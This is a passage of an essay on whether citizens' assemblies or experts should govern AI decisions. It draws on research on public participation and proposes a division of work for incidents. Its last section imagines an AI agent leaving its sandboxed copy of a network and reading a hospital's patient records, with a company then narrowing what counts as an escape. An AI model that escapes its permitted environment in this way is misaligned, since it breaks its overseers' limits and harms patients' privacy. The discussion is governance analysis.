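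Waiting is also risky. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* discusses an argument by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, who compare advanced AI to oil. Rulers who live on oil revenue can ignore their citizens, and owners of machines that replace human labour might likewise lose their reasons to invest in people. If that is right, citizens have more bargaining power now than they will when the questions are clearer. The argument depends on AI replacing most human work, which has not happened, but an assembly held afterwards would struggle to win back what people had lost.

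Early deliberation is safer when it sets rules for making decisions than when it lists priorities. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* suggests that an assembly could meet before an emergency and set the bounds within which officials may act. Members might decide, for example, that a government may shut down a dangerous system for two weeks without asking anyone, but must then publicly explain its decision. They could set this rule without predicting which system would be dangerous. Afterwards, an assembly could review whether the officials had acted legitimately.

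That would also answer part of the complaint that deliberation is too slow, because the slow part would be over before the emergency began. DemocracyNext's *AI governance* describes deliberation as a way to intentionally slow things down "just enough" for decisions to become legitimate and take safety into account. Priorities still have to be set, and Landemore's provision for replacing each text with a later one is a sensible precaution against choosing them prematurely, but it works only if somebody has the money and the duty to call people together again. The first two Global Assemblies were four years apart and discussed different questions.

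## Whether participation should come before efficiency

If an assembly sets rules before an emergency, officials don't have to choose between listening and acting when one comes. But nobody can prepare for every decision about AI. Sometimes a government or a company must either involve more people or decide sooner and more cheaply, and the reasons for each depend on the kind of decision.

### Three reasons to involve people

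On one view, those who govern people owe them a say, whatever the result. *The Epistemology of Deliberative Democracy* quotes the philosopher Joshua Cohen, who describes a democratic association as one whose members justify its terms "through public argument and reasoning among equal citizens". According to New Global Politics, even wide access to AI and a fair share of its benefits would not be enough, because people would still lack a free and equal way to decide together. If a company's staff happened to write exactly the rules its Kenyan users would have chosen, the users would still have a complaint, just as adults would if a wise stranger ran their household without asking them.

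This argument leaves open how much say is enough. An American who votes for a Congress that can regulate AI companies already has some influence, and it isn't obvious that anyone also owes her a seat in an assembly. People in other countries have a stronger claim to a seat, because their votes give them no influence over these companies.

Another argument is that diverse groups find errors that experts miss. Landemore (2013), in *Deliberation, cognitive diversity, and democratic inclusiveness*, argues that "more is smarter", other things being equal and under some reasonable assumptions. Because an assembly can seat only so many people, she favours choosing its members at random.

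Suppose a hospital's new AI system has a flaw that any one engineer would have an 80% chance of finding. Five engineers with the same training might all look in the same places, so together they would still have only an 80% chance. A nurse, a porter, an interpreter, a patient and a carer might have a 40% chance each. But if they looked in different places, the chance that at least one of them found the flaw would be

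1 − 0.6⁵ ≈ 92%.

If an engineer took the porter's place, the chance would rise to about 97%. The example therefore better supports adding other people to a group of experts than replacing the experts.

It also assumes that the group recognises the flaw once somebody points it out. Benson (2021), in *The epistemic value of deliberative democracy*, criticises Landemore's approach for relying on this kind of "oracle assumption", as if an oracle confirmed the right answer whenever somebody gave it. If the five non-engineers believed whoever found the flaw only half the time, they would succeed in 46% of cases, far less often than engineers who could recognise the flaw.

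Anyone can check a complaint that an online form rejects people without a fixed address, but a prediction of how thousands of AI agents will behave together is much harder to check. Anthis and colleagues cite Benson's argument that diversity helps less as problems grow in scope and complexity. Benson concludes that diversity alone cannot show that democratic deliberation is better than every undemocratic alternative. But experts also struggle with complex problems, and people with the same training can all make the same mistake.

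People may also accept a decision more readily, and do more to carry it out, if they helped make it. Irvin and Stansbury (2004), in *Citizen Participation in Decision Making*, explain that a government may then spend less on carrying out a policy. Enríquez and colleagues add that people are more willing to accept outcomes they dislike when they believe the process was fair and inclusive.

The National Academies' *The Effects of Public Participation* describes an experiment in which the researcher Arvai gave 378 people the same information about a nuclear generator on a spacecraft. He told some that experts had planned the mission, and others that the planning had drawn equally on experts and the public. Those who believed the public had taken part supported the decision more, although both groups ranked the risks similarly.

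But none of these people had taken part. A company could therefore gain acceptance just by making people believe it had listened. That acceptance might not last, because, as Irvin and Stansbury warn, people who expect officials to follow their decisions become resentful if officials ignore those decisions.

### If experts decided better

The argument from diversity holds that including the public leads to better decisions about AI. It would fail if somebody proved that experts make better decisions than any group that includes the public.

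The argument from acceptance would still partly hold. If a safety rule prevented 90% of accidents at companies that followed it, but only 60% of companies did, it would prevent about 54% of accidents overall. A weaker rule that prevented 80% of accidents at companies that followed it would prevent 64% overall if 80% of companies did.

The duty to give people a say would apply in full whatever the result, but a more urgent duty, such as saving lives, could outweigh it.

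But such a proof is hard to imagine for a whole decision. Even if engineers could show that they predict more accurately which AI systems will fail, that wouldn't make them better judges of whether a lower risk of failure is worth delaying a new medicine by three months. Two people who agree on the forecast can still disagree about whether the delay is worth it.

### What waiting costs

Delay harms people too, and they may have had no say in how long the deliberation would last. Suppose experts could issue a rule today that would prevent ten harmful AI incidents a month, while an assembly would need six months to write a better one that would prevent twelve. Waiting for the assembly would allow 60 incidents that the experts' rule would have prevented. The assembly's rule would then prevent two more incidents a month than the experts' rule, so it would need another 30 months to make up the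 difference. By then, AI might have changed so much that neither rule was useful.

Officials could avoid this loss by adopting the experts' rule at once and replacing it six months later. But they would have to be willing to reopen a decision that companies had already adapted to.

In an emergency, even a short consultation may take too long. If an AI agent is deleting a hospital's records, someone has to disconnect it within minutes. Irvin and Stansbury quote a researcher named Weeks, who described a successful community dialogue. Even so, Weeks would use the method only on critical, deadlocked issues, and only when there is enough time for "a yearlong public process".

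Some questions also require knowledge that people can't acquire in a few weekends. Members of an assembly then have to trust a briefing, which gives much of the power to whoever writes it. Some evidence may also be dangerous to share. An AI company that explained to 100 citizens how its agent had broken out of a secure system would be giving them a method that criminals could use. If each citizen had an independent 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%.

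If a company waits for public deliberation, its rivals may not, and customers who switch to a faster company then live with its rules. A law could make every company in one country wait, but not those abroad.

#### Procedure as a weapon

Slow procedures can also help the people they were supposed to restrain. In *The Procedure Fetish*, the American law professor Nicholas Bagley challenges the usual defences of the many rules that government agencies must follow before they act. According to *Dissecting the Procedure Fetish* (Kirgis, 2024), Bagley thinks these rules spread because Congress and the public wanted to hold agencies accountable, and because agencies with a weak basis in the constitution wanted legitimacy. Bagley rejects both justifications and blames lawyers in particular for defending the rules.

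Suppose a regulator must publish its evidence, invite comments and answer each objection before it can suspend a dangerous AI system. The developer can pay lawyers to file a thousand objections, while a parents' group may manage one. Every step that lets the public take part also gives the developer another chance to delay the suspension. Irvin and Stansbury cite an account of an environmental process whose designers deliberately made it slow to protect the status quo.

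This is a serious objection to open consultations and stakeholder processes, and the drafting of the EU's Code of Practice gives it some support. It applies less to citizens' assemblies with a fixed end date, because a company can't send its staff to sit in them or prolong them by filing objections. A company can still lobby the organisers over what question the assembly considers and which witnesses it hears.

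#### Money and existing institutions

Irvin and Stansbury estimate that a trained official might need only a month, a day or even an hour to reach the same decision as a citizens' group. Money spent on meetings also leaves less for carrying out the decision. In a rich country, one assembly costs little compared with a bad national law on AI. But a government that held an assembly on every AI system it bought would soon have little money left to buy the systems.

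In *Against “Democratizing AI”*, Himmelreich (2022) presents five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, from development to deployment. He is wary of adding another layer of bureaucracy and would rely on existing political institutions. This advice is sensible for a city whose elected council can already question its officials, but less helpful at global scale, where no existing institution has authority over all the main developers.

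The disagreement is also partly about what "democratising AI" means. In *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025) argue that eight common arguments against it are misconceptions, but acknowledge that people still disagree about the term. Somebody could accept Himmelreich's objections to broad, direct participation and still want elected governments to control AI companies much more tightly.

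### A forum that one citizen attended

Irvin and Stansbury had seen an attempt at public participation fail. They received a US government grant to bring people together in Omaha, Nebraska, to plan the future of a creek that engineers had turned into a straight, grassy ditch. The options included restoring habitats, building parks and adding flood defences. They advertised in newspapers and shopping malls, telephoned people and offered free pizza. Fifteen citizens promised to attend the main forum, but only one came.

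Residents were used to the ditch and saw no crisis. They also knew from the start that their conclusions would be advisory. Property developers stayed away, probably because the existing rules already suited them. Irvin and Stansbury conclude that many people would rather pay taxes for a competent official than spend their evenings in meetings.

The forum relied on unpaid volunteers, so its failure is weaker evidence about assemblies that pay their members and choose them by lottery. However, the review cites research in which volunteer panels learned more and reached more effective decisions than randomly chosen citizen juries, although the juries were more representative.

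Irvin and Stansbury list the conditions that make participation costly or valuable, and add that no single condition is decisive. The table applies some of them to a worldwide deliberation on frontier AI.

| Condition | Effect | Worldwide deliberation on frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants live far apart | Higher cost | Online meetings save travel but still need interpreters and suitable hours |
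| Poor people are central to the issue but lack time | Higher cost | True, unless organisers pay them properly |
| Participants need complex technical knowledge | Higher cost | True of some questions, such as how to test a model |
| Participants can't influence much of the population | Lower benefit | A few hundred people can't persuade eight billion |
| Those in power are likely to ignore the result | Lower benefit | True of most processes so far |
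| People distrust those who decide | Higher benefit | True of AI companies in the United States |
| Politics is deadlocked | Higher benefit | True of the pace of development |

A worldwide deliberation would demand a lot of its participants but could be very useful. Organisers can ease some of that burden by paying participants and providing interpreters. Only governments and companies can promise to act on the result, and such a promise would cost them little money, though it would limit their freedom somewhat.

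### Who gets heard

Even a well-paid, carefully selected assembly may favour people who are used to being listened to. The American political scientist Lynn Sanders made this objection in the 1990s. Anthis and colleagues cite her among the critics who say that deliberation reproduces society's inequalities of power, status and information.

For example, in a discussion of AI that monitors workers, a lawyer may explain calmly that monitoring can damage trust. A warehouse worker may be angry, lose track of her point and describe only what happened to her on one shift. The others may decide that the lawyer has the better argument, although the worker knows far more about monitoring. If she defers to the lawyer, the group will record an agreement that leaves out what she knows.

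Participation is less equal when people volunteer. Irvin and Stansbury cite research finding that 74% of members of local environmental groups in Montana had a college degree, compared with about 25% of the state's population. Choosing participants by lottery can correct this, and facilitators can share out speaking time, but neither makes people give equal weight to what each person says.

The National Academies report more encouraging evidence from a number of deliberative polls. In these polls, people who learned the most changed their opinions the most, and the changes were unrelated to social status. So low-status participants did not simply give way to the others, though this doesn't show whose arguments caused the changes.

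Sanders's objection is a better reason to change how assemblies work than to leave decisions to officials and experts, which would give the warehouse worker no seat. Workers could meet on their own first, for instance, and a facilitator could ask the whole group to respond to each person's experience before it looks for a common position.

### Evidence from environmental decisions

Researchers have compared the results of participation most thoroughly in decisions about rivers, forests, waste and pollution. Beierle and Cayford studied 239 such cases. According to the National Academies, they sorted the cases by method, from public hearings to negotiations and mediations, and rated each on whether it improved the decision, took account of public values, reduced conflict, built trust and informed the public. They rated fewer than a quarter of the public meetings and hearings as highly successful,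 compared with over 90% of the negotiations and mediations.

The five ratings tended to rise together, with a median correlation of 0.46 (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). This correlation is only moderate, but it is evidence against the view that officials must sacrifice the quality of a decision to gain the public's trust.

Beierle and Cayford noted that the more intensive processes sometimes reached consensus by leaving people out or ignoring issues. Six organisations can consider a negotiation excellent even if a seventh, which was left out, considers it terrible.

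#### Better ratings, as many lawsuits

Participants' own opinions make up much of the remaining evidence. Langbein surveyed 152 people who had helped write rules for the US Environmental Protection Agency. Participants in eight negotiated processes gave better ratings on 13 of 15 points than participants in six conventional ones, and worse ratings only on what the rule would cost their own organisation. But the negotiated rules led to lawsuits just as often, although advocates of participation often promise fewer.

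Other researchers compared 20 American estuaries where a federal programme supported participatory planning with 10 where it did not. Participants in the programme reported more trust, fairness and agreement, but they cooperated less on a measure of behaviour. The programme may have taken on more difficult estuaries, or people may find it easier to change their attitudes than their behaviour.

More time seems to help citizen boards work well. Among citizen advisory boards at eight nuclear sites, the two rated highest met for two days at a time, while similarly structured boards that met for three or four hours a month got middling ratings. But people willing to give up two days may also be more enthusiastic, and this comparison can't separate that from the effect of time.

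The closest parallel to global AI governance is the scientific assessment of problems such as climate change and ozone depletion. Mitchell and colleagues found that assessments seemed to influence policy more when stakeholders had taken part, partly because the results were more relevant to the stakeholders' decisions. The UN's scientific panel on AI could learn from this, although these stakeholders were not citizens chosen by lottery.

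The National Academies conclude that participation improves results on average but can make them worse than they would have been with less participation. They warn that people who like participation may be more likely to study it, and that reviewers who like it may be harder on studies with negative findings.

#### What the authority wanted anyway

In *Learning in participatory environmental governance*, Newig, Jager and colleagues (2019) used a larger collection of 307 published case studies from Western democracies. Researchers scored each case from the written accounts on, among other things, how intensively participants communicated, how much power they had and how well the final decision protected the environment. After accounting for other features of the process and its setting, the team found that participants' learning had no significant effect on environmental protection, although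 they had expected it to lead to better protection.

Participation may also get credit for what officials intended all along. Jager, Challies and colleagues (2019), in *Does Participatory Governance Benefit Environmental Outcomes?*, found high correlations between participation and environmental protection in the same collection. Most of these largely disappeared when they allowed for the authority's own goals. In simplified form, they estimated

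protection = *a* + *b* × participation + *c* × the authority's goals,

where *b* and *c* measure how much each factor matters. Suppose a minister who wants a clean river also likes public meetings. Without the last term, the calculation would give the meetings credit for the minister's intentions, and *b* would be too high. Even with that term, Jager and colleagues found that decisions protected the environment better when participants had real influence. Deliberation also helped, but simpler forms of communication did not.

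The team's later results were more favourable. *Pathways to Implementation* (2020) reports that participation generally improved environmental protection by bringing people closer together in their views and making them more capable. In a further analysis of 305 cases, the team found effects that remained after accounting for the authority's goals, and power was again the most reliable predictor.

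That is discouraging for organisers of consultations and company forums that leave every decision to the host. It does not show that a worldwide assembly with power would make good decisions about AI, because all the cases come from Western democracies and concern the environment. The team also scored the content of each decision, not its effect on the environment.

These comparisons contain little about efficiency. Irvin and Stansbury noted that few researchers had looked closely at what participation costs compared with other ways of deciding. The evidence therefore gives some reason to expect that participation with real power improves decisions, but it doesn't show whether the improvement is worth six months.

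### Dividing the work between the public and experts

Under the proposal, an assembly would set limits before an emergency. Experts would diagnose incidents, officials would respond within the limits, and the assembly would review the response afterwards. This would avoid having to choose between participation and speed in every case.

Incidents like the 2026 intrusions by AI companies' agents would test this arrangement. Suppose a company is testing an agent that repairs software. The agent is allowed to work only on a copy of a network, but it gets out and reads patient records on a hospital's computers.

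| Time | Decision | Who decides | What citizens settled beforehand |
|---|---|---|---|
| First minutes | Disconnect the agent | The company's engineers | They must stop it first and explain later |
| First day | Find out how it escaped and warn the hospital | Engineers and outside investigators | How soon the company must warn those affected |
| Following weeks | Restart the agent or keep it switched off | A regulator, with expert advice | How much risk is acceptable and how long a pause may last |
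| Months later | Judge the response and revise the limits | A citizens' assembly | What records the company must keep and hand over |

The first two steps work well. Hardly anyone would want an assembly to vote on whether to disconnect the agent, and investigating computer code requires people who understand it.

The decision to restart is harder. Suppose the engineers repair the agent and estimate that it will now leave its permitted area once in 10,000 tasks. With three more months of work, they could make that once in 100,000. If customers give the agent a million tasks a year, restarting now would lead to about 100 escapes a year, and waiting would lead to about ten. The estimates are technical, but deciding how many escapes to accept in exchange for an earlier restart is a value judgment. If citizens had already set a limit of 20 a year, the agent would have to stay off for three more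 months, and nobody would need to call a new assembly.

But somebody also has to decide what counts as an escape. The company might count only cases in which the agent changes or copies a file, not those in which it just reads one. If that reduced the estimate from 100 to 15, the agent could restart at once with its behavior unchanged. The company could present the definition as a technical detail, but the patients whose records the agent had read would probably disagree.

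#### Who decides what is technical

Companies have an incentive to call a question technical because they employ most of the technical experts. Publix calls on the public to resist corporate decisions about AI that are "framed as purely technical", and to ask who decides what counts as progress. DemocracyNext also treats who decides, and how, as political questions. Campaigners have the opposite incentive to companies, because they gain influence when a question moves from a laboratory to a public meeting.

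One test of whether a question involves values is whether two people who agreed on all the facts might still disagree about what to do. By this test, how often an AI agent reads outside files is a technical question, while whether reading a file counts as an escape involves values. Few decisions are entirely technical or entirely about values, but the test can help people separate the parts.

The company shouldn't have the final say on how the test is applied. During an incident, engineers could act on their own view of what was technical, and an independent regulator could overrule them within days. An assembly could later decide how disputed cases should be classified in future. This would keep the response fast, but a wrong classification might stand for months.

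Deciding quickly and reviewing the decision later is tolerable when people can reverse it. A company can restart an agent that it switched off unnecessarily. But if it publishes the weights of a dangerous model, nobody can recall all the copies, and reviewers can only assign blame afterwards. Participation should come first for decisions that can't be reversed, even if it causes delay. When a running system threatens immediate harm, speed should come first, with a review afterwards.

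The distinction isn't perfect, because a pause can also do permanent harm. If a hospital relies on the agent to keep its computers working, patients may suffer while the agent is off. Citizens would need to set limits on pauses as well as on risks, and perhaps require hospitals to keep a substitute ready.

The later review depends on records that the company controls. Since some of these records would be too dangerous to show to 100 people, a few investigators with full access could report to the assembly and answer its questions. The members would have to trust these investigators, so the company should not choose or pay them.

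Within one country, a parliament could give the assembly its mandate and require companies to hand over their records. But if the agent's developer were in California and the hospital in Nairobi, Kenya's parliament could make rules for the hospital but would struggle to get records from the developer. Unless an American authority intervened, the developer would decide for itself whether reading the patients' files counted as an escape.
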